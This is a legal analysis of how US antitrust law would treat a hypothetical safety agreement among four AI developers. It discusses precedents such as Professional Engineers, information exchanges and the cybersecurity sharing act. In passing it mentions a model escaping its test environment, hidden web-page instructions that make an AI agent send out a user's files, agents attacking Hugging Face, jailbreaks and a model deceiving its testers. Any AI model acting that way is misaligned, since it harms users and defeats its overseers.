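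If the developers then showed a benefit to competition, the customer could point to less restrictive rules that would have achieved it. For example, the developers might have published the failed test results and let buyers decide, or withheld only the dangerous feature and released the rest of the model.

### The car makers who agreed on pollution controls

Rivals can harm customers without changing price or quantity. If they all agree not to improve their products, none of them loses sales to a better product. In January 1969, the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over an alleged agreement of this kind, and it named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, according to Time. The government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing equipment to control air pollution, as the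 U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969).

The alleged scheme began as cooperation that the government had encouraged. From 1955 the manufacturers shared their patents on pollution controls under a joint license. Fifteen states later sued over the same conduct. State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that the companies also agreed to install new equipment only on a common date, to limit publicity about their research, and to appraise outsiders' patents jointly. It further alleges that if one company obtained a license from an outsider, the others were to get equally good terms.

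The most specific allegation concerned a device that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. Time magazine put its cost to the buyer at $5 to $10. The states alleged that the companies could have fitted it nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that some were willing to, but that all of them agreed in 1961 to wait until 1963 outside California. The Justice Department also accused executives of claiming that it was impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It alleged that the companies eventually did so only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

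No court decided whether these allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into an enforceable order, but admitted nothing. According to a summary printed with Judge Curtis's order in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981), the October 1969 decree forbade them to share confidential information on emissions technology or to present a united front to regulators.

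The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms but kept the central prohibition. The companies still could not conspire to limit the development or sale of pollution controls, or agree to delay installation "or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". The new text expressly allowed lawful agreements on joint research, which partly addressed Chrysler's 1969 complaint that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

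A settlement without findings is weak authority, but the case shows that the Justice Department was willing to treat an agreement about quality as a restraint of trade. European regulators later fined car makers over a comparable agreement on emissions. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the department's antitrust division, warns that AI laboratories could face a similar accusation if they agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to the French technology news site Clubic.

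Clauses B and C set a minimum, and any of the four developers may test more or spend more on safety. The car makers, by contrast, allegedly set a ceiling on quality, so that no company would offer cleaner cars before the others did. A clause could turn into a ceiling if the developers added terms like those the car makers allegedly used, such as a ban on advertising their safety records or a common date before which none could adopt new safeguards. The most careful developer could then no longer win customers by being safer.

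### When a minimum is also a maximum

A floor can still be harmful, since the classic cartel sets a minimum price. Clause C sets a minimum for safety work, but compute used for safety can't also be used for capabilities. If a developer's total research compute is fixed, a 15 percent minimum for safety limits capabilities work to 85 percent.

If a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 5 for safety, it has 95 left for capability work. Clause C would require it to move 10 more units to safety, which would cut its capability work to 85 units, a reduction of about 10.5 percent (10 ÷ 95). The table compares this developer with two others of the same size.

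| Safety share before clause C | Capability work before | Capability work after, with fixed compute | Cut | Extra compute needed to avoid the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 units | 85 units | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 90 units | 85 units | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 80 units | 80 units | None | None |

The last column shows what changes if a developer can buy more compute. The developer at 5 percent needs a total of 95 ÷ 0.85, or about 111.8 units, to keep its capability work at 95. If it buys the extra 11.8 units, clause C costs it money but doesn't reduce its capability work. Whether it can buy them depends on the supply of chips and data centers. If these are scarce, developers below the minimum would partly be bidding against one another, which would raise the price of compute.

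Growth that would have happened anyway does not remove the restriction. Suppose the same developer was already planning to double its research compute to 200 units. It would have used 190 of them for capabilities without clause C, but can use only 170 with it. Its capability work would still grow by 79 percent from last year, but a plaintiff would compare 170 with 190 and find the same 10.5 percent loss.

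The drafters could reduce this loss by requiring a fixed amount of safety work instead of a share. If clause C demanded 15 units regardless of size, the developer with 200 units could spend 185 on capabilities, only 2.6 percent less than 190. But a fixed amount provides less protection as models grow.

A cut in research compute is also different from a cut in output, because customers buy models rather than research. Some safety research makes models more useful to customers, for example by making them follow instructions more reliably. The plaintiff would need evidence beyond the arithmetic that the loss of 20 units of capability work led to later or worse models. The developers' own planning documents may contain that evidence.

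### The five clauses, one by one

**Clause A, incident reports.** Reporting a safety incident does not stop anyone from selling anything, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The main risk is that a report also includes information such as the model's planned release date, which would help rivals coordinate their own releases.

The common tests in Clause B resemble an industry standard, and courts usually judge private standards under the rule of reason. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products, but that standards can also benefit buyers. The Court was troubled by how makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had used the process. They had packed a standards body's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

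Clause B carries the same danger if the two largest developers write tests that their smallest rival's design is bound to fail. The length of the tests also matters, because a four-month test limits how fast anyone can release models, while a one-week test adds little delay. The law is also less certain if developers test one another's unreleased models. Felstead wrote in Lawfare that access to such models raises more antitrust uncertainty than milder forms of cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public.

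A court would probably apply the rule of reason to **Clause C, the safety share**, as well, though this is less certain. The clause limits how companies use an input and affects what they sell only indirectly. A plaintiff might cite *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), in which pasta makers facing a shortage of durum wheat agreed to use no more than half durum in their products. An appeals court treated this as price fixing because the purpose was to stop competition for durum from driving up its price. Clause C, by contrast, does not limit the total compute developers may buy and may even lead them to buy more. It would look much worse if emails showed that the developers chose 15 percent because it was enough to slow down the one that was catching up.

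**Clause D (holding back failed models)** is the clause most likely to fall under the per se rule, and it has two serious readings.

On the first reading, clause D is a naked output restriction, because four rivals promise not to sell certain finished products and the promise creates nothing new. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, says that refusals by competitors to produce certain products are usually illegal per se. Clause D also isn't needed for the tests in clause B, since each developer could run them and then decide for itself whether to release the model.

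On the second reading, clause D is ancillary to joint work on safety. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued on LinkedIn that agreements preventing catastrophic risk increase output, promote competition and fall under the ancillary restraints doctrine. Withholding a model could increase expected output if releasing it risked a large enough accident. For example, releasing a failed model might add $1 billion in sales but carry a 5 percent chance of an accident that shut down $100 billion of the industry's sales. The expected loss would be $5 billion, so withholding the model would increase expected sales by $4 billion.

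A restraint is ancillary only if a collaboration needs it, and that calculation shows only that withholding the model may be a good idea. Lawrence's argument would be stronger if it addressed free riding. Suppose the developers pool money and researchers to design demanding tests. A developer that withheld a failed model would lose sales to a developer that released one, so each would press for easier tests or hide its bad results. Clause D would then protect the joint testing project, as the promise in *Polk Bros.* protected the shared store.

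The comparison is plausible but incomplete. The retailers' cooperation in *Polk Bros.* produced a building, and the local movers in *Rothery* used Atlas's equipment and name. As written, the four-firm agreement creates no laboratory, shared staff or common product. It also doesn't limit how long a failed model must wait, so clause D could outlast any problem the tests had found. On these terms, the first reading seems stronger, although the arrangement's novelty might still persuade a judge to hear the developers' reasons.

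Better drafting could change that. The developers could set up a joint testing laboratory with its own budget, apply clause D only to the specific dangers it tests for, and automatically allow a model's release once it passed a repeat test. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, makes a related point in Clubic's report. He thinks the laboratories have limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasized joint safety protocols and described slower releases as a consequence of those protocols.

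Rewording the agreement would do little to change how a court classifies it. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second agreement omits the restriction, though Holland & Knight present the difference as a matter of framing. If the developers keep clause D but call it a safety protocol, a judge will still see that it bars them from selling a failed model.

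**Clause E, the auditor and the penalty.** An auditor and a penalty do not restrict competition by themselves, so a court would classify them with the promises they enforce.

The flat $500 million penalty could cause a separate problem, because it weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If annual sales in the market total $50 billion, the penalty is 2.5 percent of a year's sales for the largest developer and 10 percent for the smallest. The smallest might well sign anyway if the other three refused to share the tests with anyone who didn't sign. A plaintiff could then argue that the three larger developers had used the agreement to control a weaker rival.

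## Whether safety can justify the restraint in US law

If the judge agrees to hear why the four developers hold back failed models, the developers will presumably answer that the models are dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without asking whether the danger was real.

### The engineers who would not bid

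The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed structures such as bridges and factories. Its code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If they could not agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer had to withdraw if a client insisted on comparing prices first. The government sued the society in 1972.

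The society admitted the facts but argued that the ban protected the public. It said that designing a structure well takes expensive testing and calculation, and that engineers who had to compete on price would do less of both, so some of their designs would be unsafe. Cullen O'Keefe's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* points out that this closely resembles the case against racing in AI, where competition also leads to too little spending on safety.

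The trial court made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to dangerous engineering, because it thought the question irrelevant. The Supreme Court agreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. A court applying it asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress has already decided that competition is good, so a defendant who thinks it is harmful in a particular industry must ask Congress for an exemption.

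Stevens also thought the defense proved the government's case, because the ban could make engineers more careful only by keeping fees higher than they would have been with bidding. A safety defense of Clause D has the same weakness, since the clause protects the public by denying customers a model that some would have bought.

Stevens accepted that the cheapest engineer might do worse work. An individual client could sensibly choose on quality, and an individual engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. The ban, however, imposed the society's view on every client, even an expert with a simple project. The society argued that Congress made federal agencies choose engineers in much the same way. Stevens answered that one buyer's decision not to seek bids does not entitle sellers to force that decision on other buyers. By the same reasoning, developers could not justify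 clause D by showing that the Pentagon refuses to buy models that fail the tests.

Finally, Stevens refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, and exempting them all would amount to repealing the statute. AI developers would reply that a bad bridge kills dozens of people while an AI catastrophe could kill millions. That is a strong argument for changing the law, but Stevens's reasoning does not depend on how many people are at risk.

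### The room that remained for ethical rules

Stevens did accept that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition and so satisfy the rule of reason. The society could, for example, ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote he also cited decisions upholding safety-related limits on marketing, so long as they did not harm competition and reasonably served the seller's aim of protecting the public or avoiding liability. In one of these, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), a maker of hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional lines to the general public. That precedent is of limited use to the four developers because it involved a manufacturer controlling its own distributor, whereas they would be restricting one another.

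Four justices joined this part of Stevens's opinion, giving it a majority. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the society should lose but would have left open whether a profession could ever justify a restraint by benefits other than competition. He found the ban far too broad because it stopped several engineers from quoting prices even to a client who had given each of them full information. He also worried about rules such as a medical association's minimum standards of competence, which may be worth having even if they reduce the number of doctors. A judge who shared Blackmun's view might accept a version of clause D that covered only a few specific dangers, but later Supreme Court decisions have mostly followed Stevens.

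Lawyers disagree about which test the Court applied. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in the society's own magazine, describes the ban as a per se violation. In 1986, however, the Court cited the case as an example of its reluctance to condemn professional rules per se. Even if developers persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, they still need a justification that concerns competition, because Stevens rejected the safety defense under that rule.

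### Other defendants with a good cause

The U.S. Supreme Court showed this in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. A group of fewer than 100 dentists agreed not to send any, arguing that x-rays alone were a poor basis for diagnosis and that insurers might refuse treatment patients needed. The Court applied the rule of reason and ruled unanimously against the dentists. In the Court's view, they were arguing, as the engineers had, that customers with more information would make dangerous choices.

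The justices added that the dentists had no evidence of harm to any patient. In its reply brief, the government had argued that this gap made it unnecessary to decide how claims about quality should count, but the Court also rejected the dentists' claim about quality on the law. It also held that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it may be illegal. The four developers therefore could not defend a boycott of a reckless rival by saying that the rival was breaking the law.

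In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a boycott's social purpose did not make it any less unlawful. About 100 lawyers regularly defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they refused to take new cases until the city paid more. Within two weeks the system was close to collapse and the city had raised the rate to $35. An administrative judge proposed dismissing the FTC's complaint, partly because higher fees would attract more lawyers and so improve the defense of poor clients. The Supreme Court instead held that the boycott was a naked restraint on price and output.

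Unlike the Washington lawyers, AI developers who hold back a model are not demanding more money for it. But jointly refusing to release models until Congress passes a safety law would still be legally risky, because the lawyers also wanted legislation and the Court held that this did not protect their boycott.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could offer them. The NCAA argued that the limits preserved amateur sport. According to NSPE, the Court reaffirmed *Professional Engineers* and concluded that anyone who wants an exception to the Sherman Act should ask Congress. The trial court had, however, left in place the limits on pay unrelated to education. It accepted that some limits on pay could help competition, because some fans value college sport as distinct from professional sport. Courts can therefore consider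 a value such as amateurism when customers want it and the restraint helps to provide it.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Many customers also want safe AI models, but they may not be able to recognize them. Suppose half the models on sale are safe and half are not. A safe model is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $40 and costs $30. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay only the average value, $70. Suppliers of safe models then lose $10 on each sale and leave the market. Buyers will then pay only $40 for the unsafe models that remain. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

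A reliable safety test would solve this problem. Buyers would pay up to $100 for a model that had passed, and suppliers of safe models would return to the market. Stevens's objection would not apply, because the test would restore a choice that buyers had lost. The Supreme Court's reasoning about dentists' advertising in *California Dental* supports this argument.

However, publishing the test results would be enough to inform buyers. Some may still prefer the unsafe model at $40, and clause D would stop them from buying it. To defend the clause, the developers would have to show that buyers would ignore or misunderstand the results. That might be true of parents choosing a chatbot for a child, but it is harder to believe of a bank with its own security team. The argument is also close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in the Indiana dentists' case.

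A more serious gap in the argument is that, according to O'Keefe, the benefits must go to consumers of the product, so a reduced risk to the general public does not count. If an AI model helps its user make a biological weapon, the user may be satisfied with it, and the people who need protection are not customers. Hidden quality is therefore a better justification for tests for ordinary defects, such as bad medical advice or leaked business data, than for tests for the catastrophic risks that make developers want an agreement.

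### Preventing a disaster that would shrink the market

David Lawrence, the former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. His argument covers harm to strangers, provided the harm would reduce sales of AI. In the earlier example, releasing a failed model added $1 billion in sales but carried a 5 percent chance of an accident that would destroy $100 billion of the industry's sales.

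The same numbers show why developers might need an agreement to prevent the accident. Suppose whichever developer releases the model keeps the whole $1 billion, and the developers split the cost of an accident in proportion to their shares of sales. If each acted alone, the four developers would decide as follows.

| Developer's share of sales | Sales it would lose in an accident | Expected loss at 5 percent | What it would do alone |
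|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $40 billion | $2 billion | Hold the model back |
| 25% | $25 billion | $1.25 billion | Hold the model back |
| 20% | $20 billion | $1 billion | Either |
| 10% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | Release it |

The smallest developer would release the model because most of the loss would fall on others. Clause D would prevent the release, which would raise the industry's expected sales. A plaintiff would point out that the clause makes little difference to anyone except the smallest developer. The larger developers would need to show that they were worried about the danger and not about losing customers to the smallest developer.

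They would also have to prove their numbers. With these figures, holding the model back increases expected sales only if the chance of the accident is above 1 percent ($1 billion ÷ $100 billion). A failed test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but a judge could not tell from it whether the chance of a disaster is 5 percent or 0.05 percent. Experts on the two sides could easily disagree by a factor of 100, since they would have no record of similar accidents.

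The precedents are mixed. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* said they were saving their industry from ruinous competition, and the Court rejected that defense. But they feared low prices, which benefit customers, whereas customers would gain nothing from an accident that shut the market down. That difference gives a judge a good reason to consider Lawrence's argument, although a long line of cases would weigh against it. Under that argument, a catastrophe also matters only to the extent that it reduces sales, so an accident's death toll, even in the thousands, would not count if customers kept buying AI models.

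### A code of ethics for AI engineers

O'Keefe suggests that engineers make the promise instead of their employers. A professional body, like the American Medical Association, would forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional rules that they would have condemned per se among ordinary businesses. O'Keefe draws three conditions for this treatment from the cases: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as buyers' lack of information.

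Such rules already exist in engineering. In 2015, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers advised that an engineer could not write software that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against any engineering ethics rule except the bidding ban.

He claims only that there is a "colorable argument", meaning one plausible enough to put to a court, that the rule of reason would apply, not that the code would survive it. In one of his own examples, *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, the association lost even under the rule of reason. Its ethics rules had kept doctors from working with chiropractors. In 1983 an appeals court applied the rule of reason and also allowed a defense based on patient care. The association had to prove that its concern was genuine, reasonable and its main motive, and that a less restrictive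 rule would not have been enough. It failed to prove this at a later trial, and the appeals court upheld the judgment against it in 1990.

The condition about output is the hardest to meet, because a company cannot sell a model that its engineers refuse to build. O'Keefe answers that courts worry about producers limiting supply to raise prices, and that refusing to make a defective product at all does not have that effect. This distinction is weak, because he also warns about rivals that jointly refuse to make a product. He also says that engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule, but many AI researchers own shares in the companies they work for.

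The code might also be hard to enforce. A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the license needed to practice, while nobody needs a license to train an AI model. The four developers could enforce the code by agreeing to dismiss any engineer who broke it, but that would again be a horizontal agreement between companies.

### Why private safety standards often survive

Private bodies set safety standards for thousands of products, and most never face a successful antitrust suit. Buyers can learn from a standard what they are getting, and they can usually ignore it. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said such standards can help competition when they are based on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and when the procedures for setting them keep companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

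Courts are much stricter when buyers cannot ignore the standard. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival manufacturers, had twice refused its heater a seal of approval. It alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that the utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone using the heater, which kept customers from judging the heater for themselves. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal conspiracy.

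An appeals court reached the opposite result in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). The plaintiff made steel rods for oil-well pumps and complained that the institute had been slow to approve them. The court ruled for the institute because the institute had only expressed an opinion, and oil companies remained free to buy rods without its mark.

A company can also use a technical committee against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices sat on the society's boiler subcommittee. He helped write a letter asking the society about them, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply that cast doubt on Hydrolevel's design. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers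 from buying from Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and did not profit from it. If the four developers lend engineers to a joint testing body, that body could be liable if one of those engineers interferes with a competitor's test.

In *Allied Tube*, steel companies recruited 230 new members into a standards body to vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court was not persuaded by their argument that they had followed the body's rules. So a safety standard is fairly secure against antitrust challenge if outsiders can take part in writing it, its requirements have a published technical basis, people without a stake in the result apply them, and nobody punishes customers or suppliers who ignore them.

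### Outsiders and Project Glasswing

A safety program can also harm competitors by leaving them out. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix weaknesses in critical software. Tech Jack Solutions' *Project Glasswing Explained* (2026) lists 12 founding members, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release because attackers could use it to find the same weaknesses.

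Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket's *Project Glasswing* that the arrangement, which had grown to more than 40 companies, may violate Section 1. Google can use the model to secure its browser while competing browsers go without it, and CrowdStrike has access that smaller security firms lack. When the model or something like it becomes public, the companies left out will be easier to attack. Singh also fears that members could use the model to improve their commercial products, or that their shared "best practices" could become standards that keep out newcomers. She also doubts the danger, noting that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the feared large-scale harms never appeared.

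Singh's concern about outsiders is well founded, but her suggestion that this could be a per se illegal boycott seems too strong. A company acting alone may usually choose its own customers. Singh needs evidence that the members agreed to keep others out, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how the membership criteria were set. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court also said that per se treatment of boycotts is generally limited to cases where powerful firms pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. Nothing in her account suggests such pressure. Outsiders may even benefit, since the Linux Foundation is a member and companies everywhere use the free software it supports.

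The four-firm agreement is more exposed than Glasswing on this point, because competitors would jointly control the tests. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. If the four developers kept their tests secret, a new company could not prove to customers that its model was equally safe. Expensive tests would also burden small newcomers more than large developers. A $20 million test would equal 0.1 percent of annual sales for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent for a newcomer with $100 million.

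### Justifying clauses B, C and D

Clause B has the best justification, because common tests help buyers compare models. The developers should publish the tests and the reasons for them, offer the tests to outsiders at an affordable price, and let any developer appeal a failed result to an independent reviewer. They should also leave cloud companies free to host untested models. If all four told their cloud suppliers to refuse such models, they would be acting much like the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*.

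Clause C is harder to justify as a benefit to buyers. A developer can devote 15 percent of its research compute to safety and still produce an unsafe model, while another may need only 8 percent to produce a safe one. Publishing each developer's percentage would inform buyers without imposing a minimum. A court may still uphold the clause, because the plaintiff must first prove that it harmed competition. If compute is plentiful and every developer can buy more, the plaintiff may fail to prove this, and the developers will not need a justification.

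Clause D is the closest to the engineers' ban, since it takes a choice away from every customer. The developers' best argument is that the clause covers only models that fail an objective test, whereas the society banned bids on all projects. This argument would be strongest for a hidden defect that injures the buyer. For example, a court might accept that small clinics cannot tell when a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, even after reading the test report. But the court would still ask why the developers could not release the model with its medical functions turned off.

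If the model fails because it helps people attack power grids, a warning to buyers will not protect the public, and some buyers will want that capability. The developers would then have to rely on Lawrence's argument about output, which no court has yet accepted for an AI safety agreement. Without that argument, they could still share the test results and let each company decide alone whether to release its model, but they would need legislation to stop a company from releasing a model that failed.

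## Sharing safety information between rivals

Clause A is the least risky clause in the four-firm agreement, as long as the incident reports contain no commercial plans. But it does not define a safety incident or limit what a report may contain, so an engineer reporting that a model had escaped its test environment might attach the whole project plan. The drafter needs to exclude such plans while still allowing the warning.

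### When an exchange breaks the law

An exchange of information can lead to liability under Section 1 in two ways. A plaintiff may use it as evidence of a further agreement, such as one to delay releases, or may challenge the exchange itself, because an arrangement to swap information is also an agreement.

The Supreme Court ruled on an exchange of the second kind in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Eighteen cardboard box makers, which together accounted for about 90 percent of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States, told one another on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. Each answered because it expected the others to answer its own requests. The Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge any particular price, because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were nearly identical,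 and a seller that knew its rival's price tended to match it rather than undercut it.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The Court explained that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can even help it, so they are not illegal per se. A judge should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges of current prices are the most likely to harm competition. The Court also held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent.

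Using an intermediary does not make an unlawful exchange of information lawful. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that fourteen oil companies had used a consultant to pool detailed data on what they paid, and planned to pay, their professional staff. An appeals court revived her suit. It was troubled that the data were current, specific enough to reveal what small groups of companies paid, and unavailable to employees.

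These cases would put the four developers in a weak position, since together they have 95 percent of sales. AI models differ more than cardboard boxes do, which makes matching a rival harder. But if the developers regularly told one another their launch dates, a plaintiff could draw a strong comparison with *Container*. A developer that knows its rivals will release nothing before September has less reason to hurry its own release in June, or to cut its prices.

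### What makes an exchange safer

For years the federal agencies offered a "safety zone" for information exchanges they would not normally challenge. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists the zone's conditions. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to include data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it, and could not let anyone identify another company's figures. The Biden administration withdrew the safety zone, and ITIF wants it restored.

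Restoring it would do little for clause A, because the agreement has four parties, not five, and the largest would exceed the 25 percent limit in any statistic weighted by sales. More importantly, a safety warning has to be recent and specific. If a developer finds a prompt that makes models leak their users' files, its rivals need the prompt that day, and an anonymous average published three months later would not help them protect their users.

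Averages can also reveal information about rivals' plans. Suppose an auditor tells the four developers that they plan to use an average of 100 units of computing power each for training next year. A developer that plans to use 160 can work out that the other three average 80, since (400 − 160) ÷ 3 = 80. It may then decide it can stay ahead with less computing power.

The antitrust risk of sharing safety information depends mostly on what is shared. Technical facts about a flaw are usually much safer to share than commercial plans, but they are not always safe. The car makers' consent decree also covered technical research, and companies that know about one another's research can all slow their own. Developers should therefore share the dangers they have found but not the safety features they are planning.

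A lawyer at the meeting can help modestly by approving the agenda, stopping any conversation that drifts toward launch plans, and keeping an accurate record. These steps do not make an exchange lawful if its subject is unlawful.

### Five things a developer might tell its rivals

Mondaq treats sharing information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as similar to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It considers sharing information about capabilities, training investment and release timing more likely to raise competition concerns. The table applies this distinction to five items.

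| Item | Risk | What a rival could do with it | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | Low | Fix the same flaw in its own models | Send the technical details at once, without customer names |
| Evaluation method | Low | Run the same test | Publish it |
| Failed test on an unreleased model | Middle | Infer what the developer is building and that its release may slip | Describe the danger and leave out the model, its score and its schedule |
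| Planned training compute | High | Predict the next model's strength and adjust its own spending | Tell only the auditor |
| Release date | High | Time its own launch and relax until then | Wait for the public announcement |

Sharing the evaluation method is low risk only while each developer remains free to ignore it. If the developers promise to use the same method, they have agreed to clause B.

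Sharing a failed test result is the hard case, because the same information helps safety and weakens competition. Suppose the developer with 25 percent of sales reports in March that its next model has failed a hacking test and needs eight more weeks of work. A rival that had been cutting its testing short to launch first now has time to finish, but it can also cancel a planned price cut. If the developer left out the eight-week delay, the report would lose most of its commercial value, and the rival would still learn which danger to look for.

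Removing the developer's name from a report would only partly hide its source. With only four parties, each recipient knows that the report came from one of the other three companies, and its engineers can probably guess which.

### The cybersecurity statement of 2014

The Justice Department and the FTC faced a similar problem when companies hesitated to tell competitors about hacking attempts. In a joint statement on April 10, 2014, the agencies said that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (Venable, *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). Their central conclusion was that "properly designed" sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). They meant technical material such as threat signatures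 and defensive measures. They also warned companies against using the exchange as "a cover to fix prices", according to the National Law Review.

The same reasoning applies easily to a flaw in an AI model. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to the statement in September 2026 when he discussed cooperation on AI safety. But the statement describes how the agencies read the law. As Venable points out, it gives companies no safe harbor or protection from liability, so a customer could still sue. Mondaq adds that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

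### The exemption Congress passed in 2015

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust clause, in the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not violate "any provision of antitrust laws" when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. Before sharing an indicator, they must remove personal information that they know has no direct bearing on the threat, so a developer could not simply forward its users' chat logs.

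Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts. It also does not permit companies to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A release date is a clear example of future competitive planning, and planned training compute is probably another.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) determines whether the exemption covers AI risks. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An attempt to steal a model clearly fits, as does a hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send out its user's files. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 should also fit, because the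 definition doesn't require a human attacker. The Act also covers descriptions of the methods used and the damage done.

It is less certain whether the exemption covers a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. It should cover one that exposes another customer's data. But if a jailbreak only gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the computer system has worked normally and the danger is to people outside it. Congress also excluded actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service, and a defendant could have trouble showing that such a jailbreak does more than violate those terms. A model that deceives its testers without attacking any system seems to fall outside the Act, as does a failed test for biological weapons knowledge.

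Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording already covers relevant research shared between laboratories, but he would prefer that Congress say so explicitly. The definitions support his caution because they are about protecting computers and data, while much of what developers fear is harm done by a computer that nobody has hacked.

The exemption is also temporary. Congress gave the Act ten years, ending on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse during that autumn's government shutdown. A stopgap revived it until January 30, 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. After it lapsed again for a few days, a renewal signed on February 3 applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. In September Congress passed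 another short extension. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the lack of a longer extension largely to Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech.

As of early November 2026, the Act was due to expire on December 11. The House had passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House bill would add a definition of AI and deal with AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Nothing in the article suggests that the bill would cover biological risks or deceptive models.

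Information that companies share while the Act is in force stays protected even if the Act later expires. Companies that kept sharing during the lapses took the risk that Congress would not renew it retroactively. The drafter of clause A should therefore limit reports to material that would be lawful to share without the exemption, and treat the exemption as extra protection.

### What developers have shared so far

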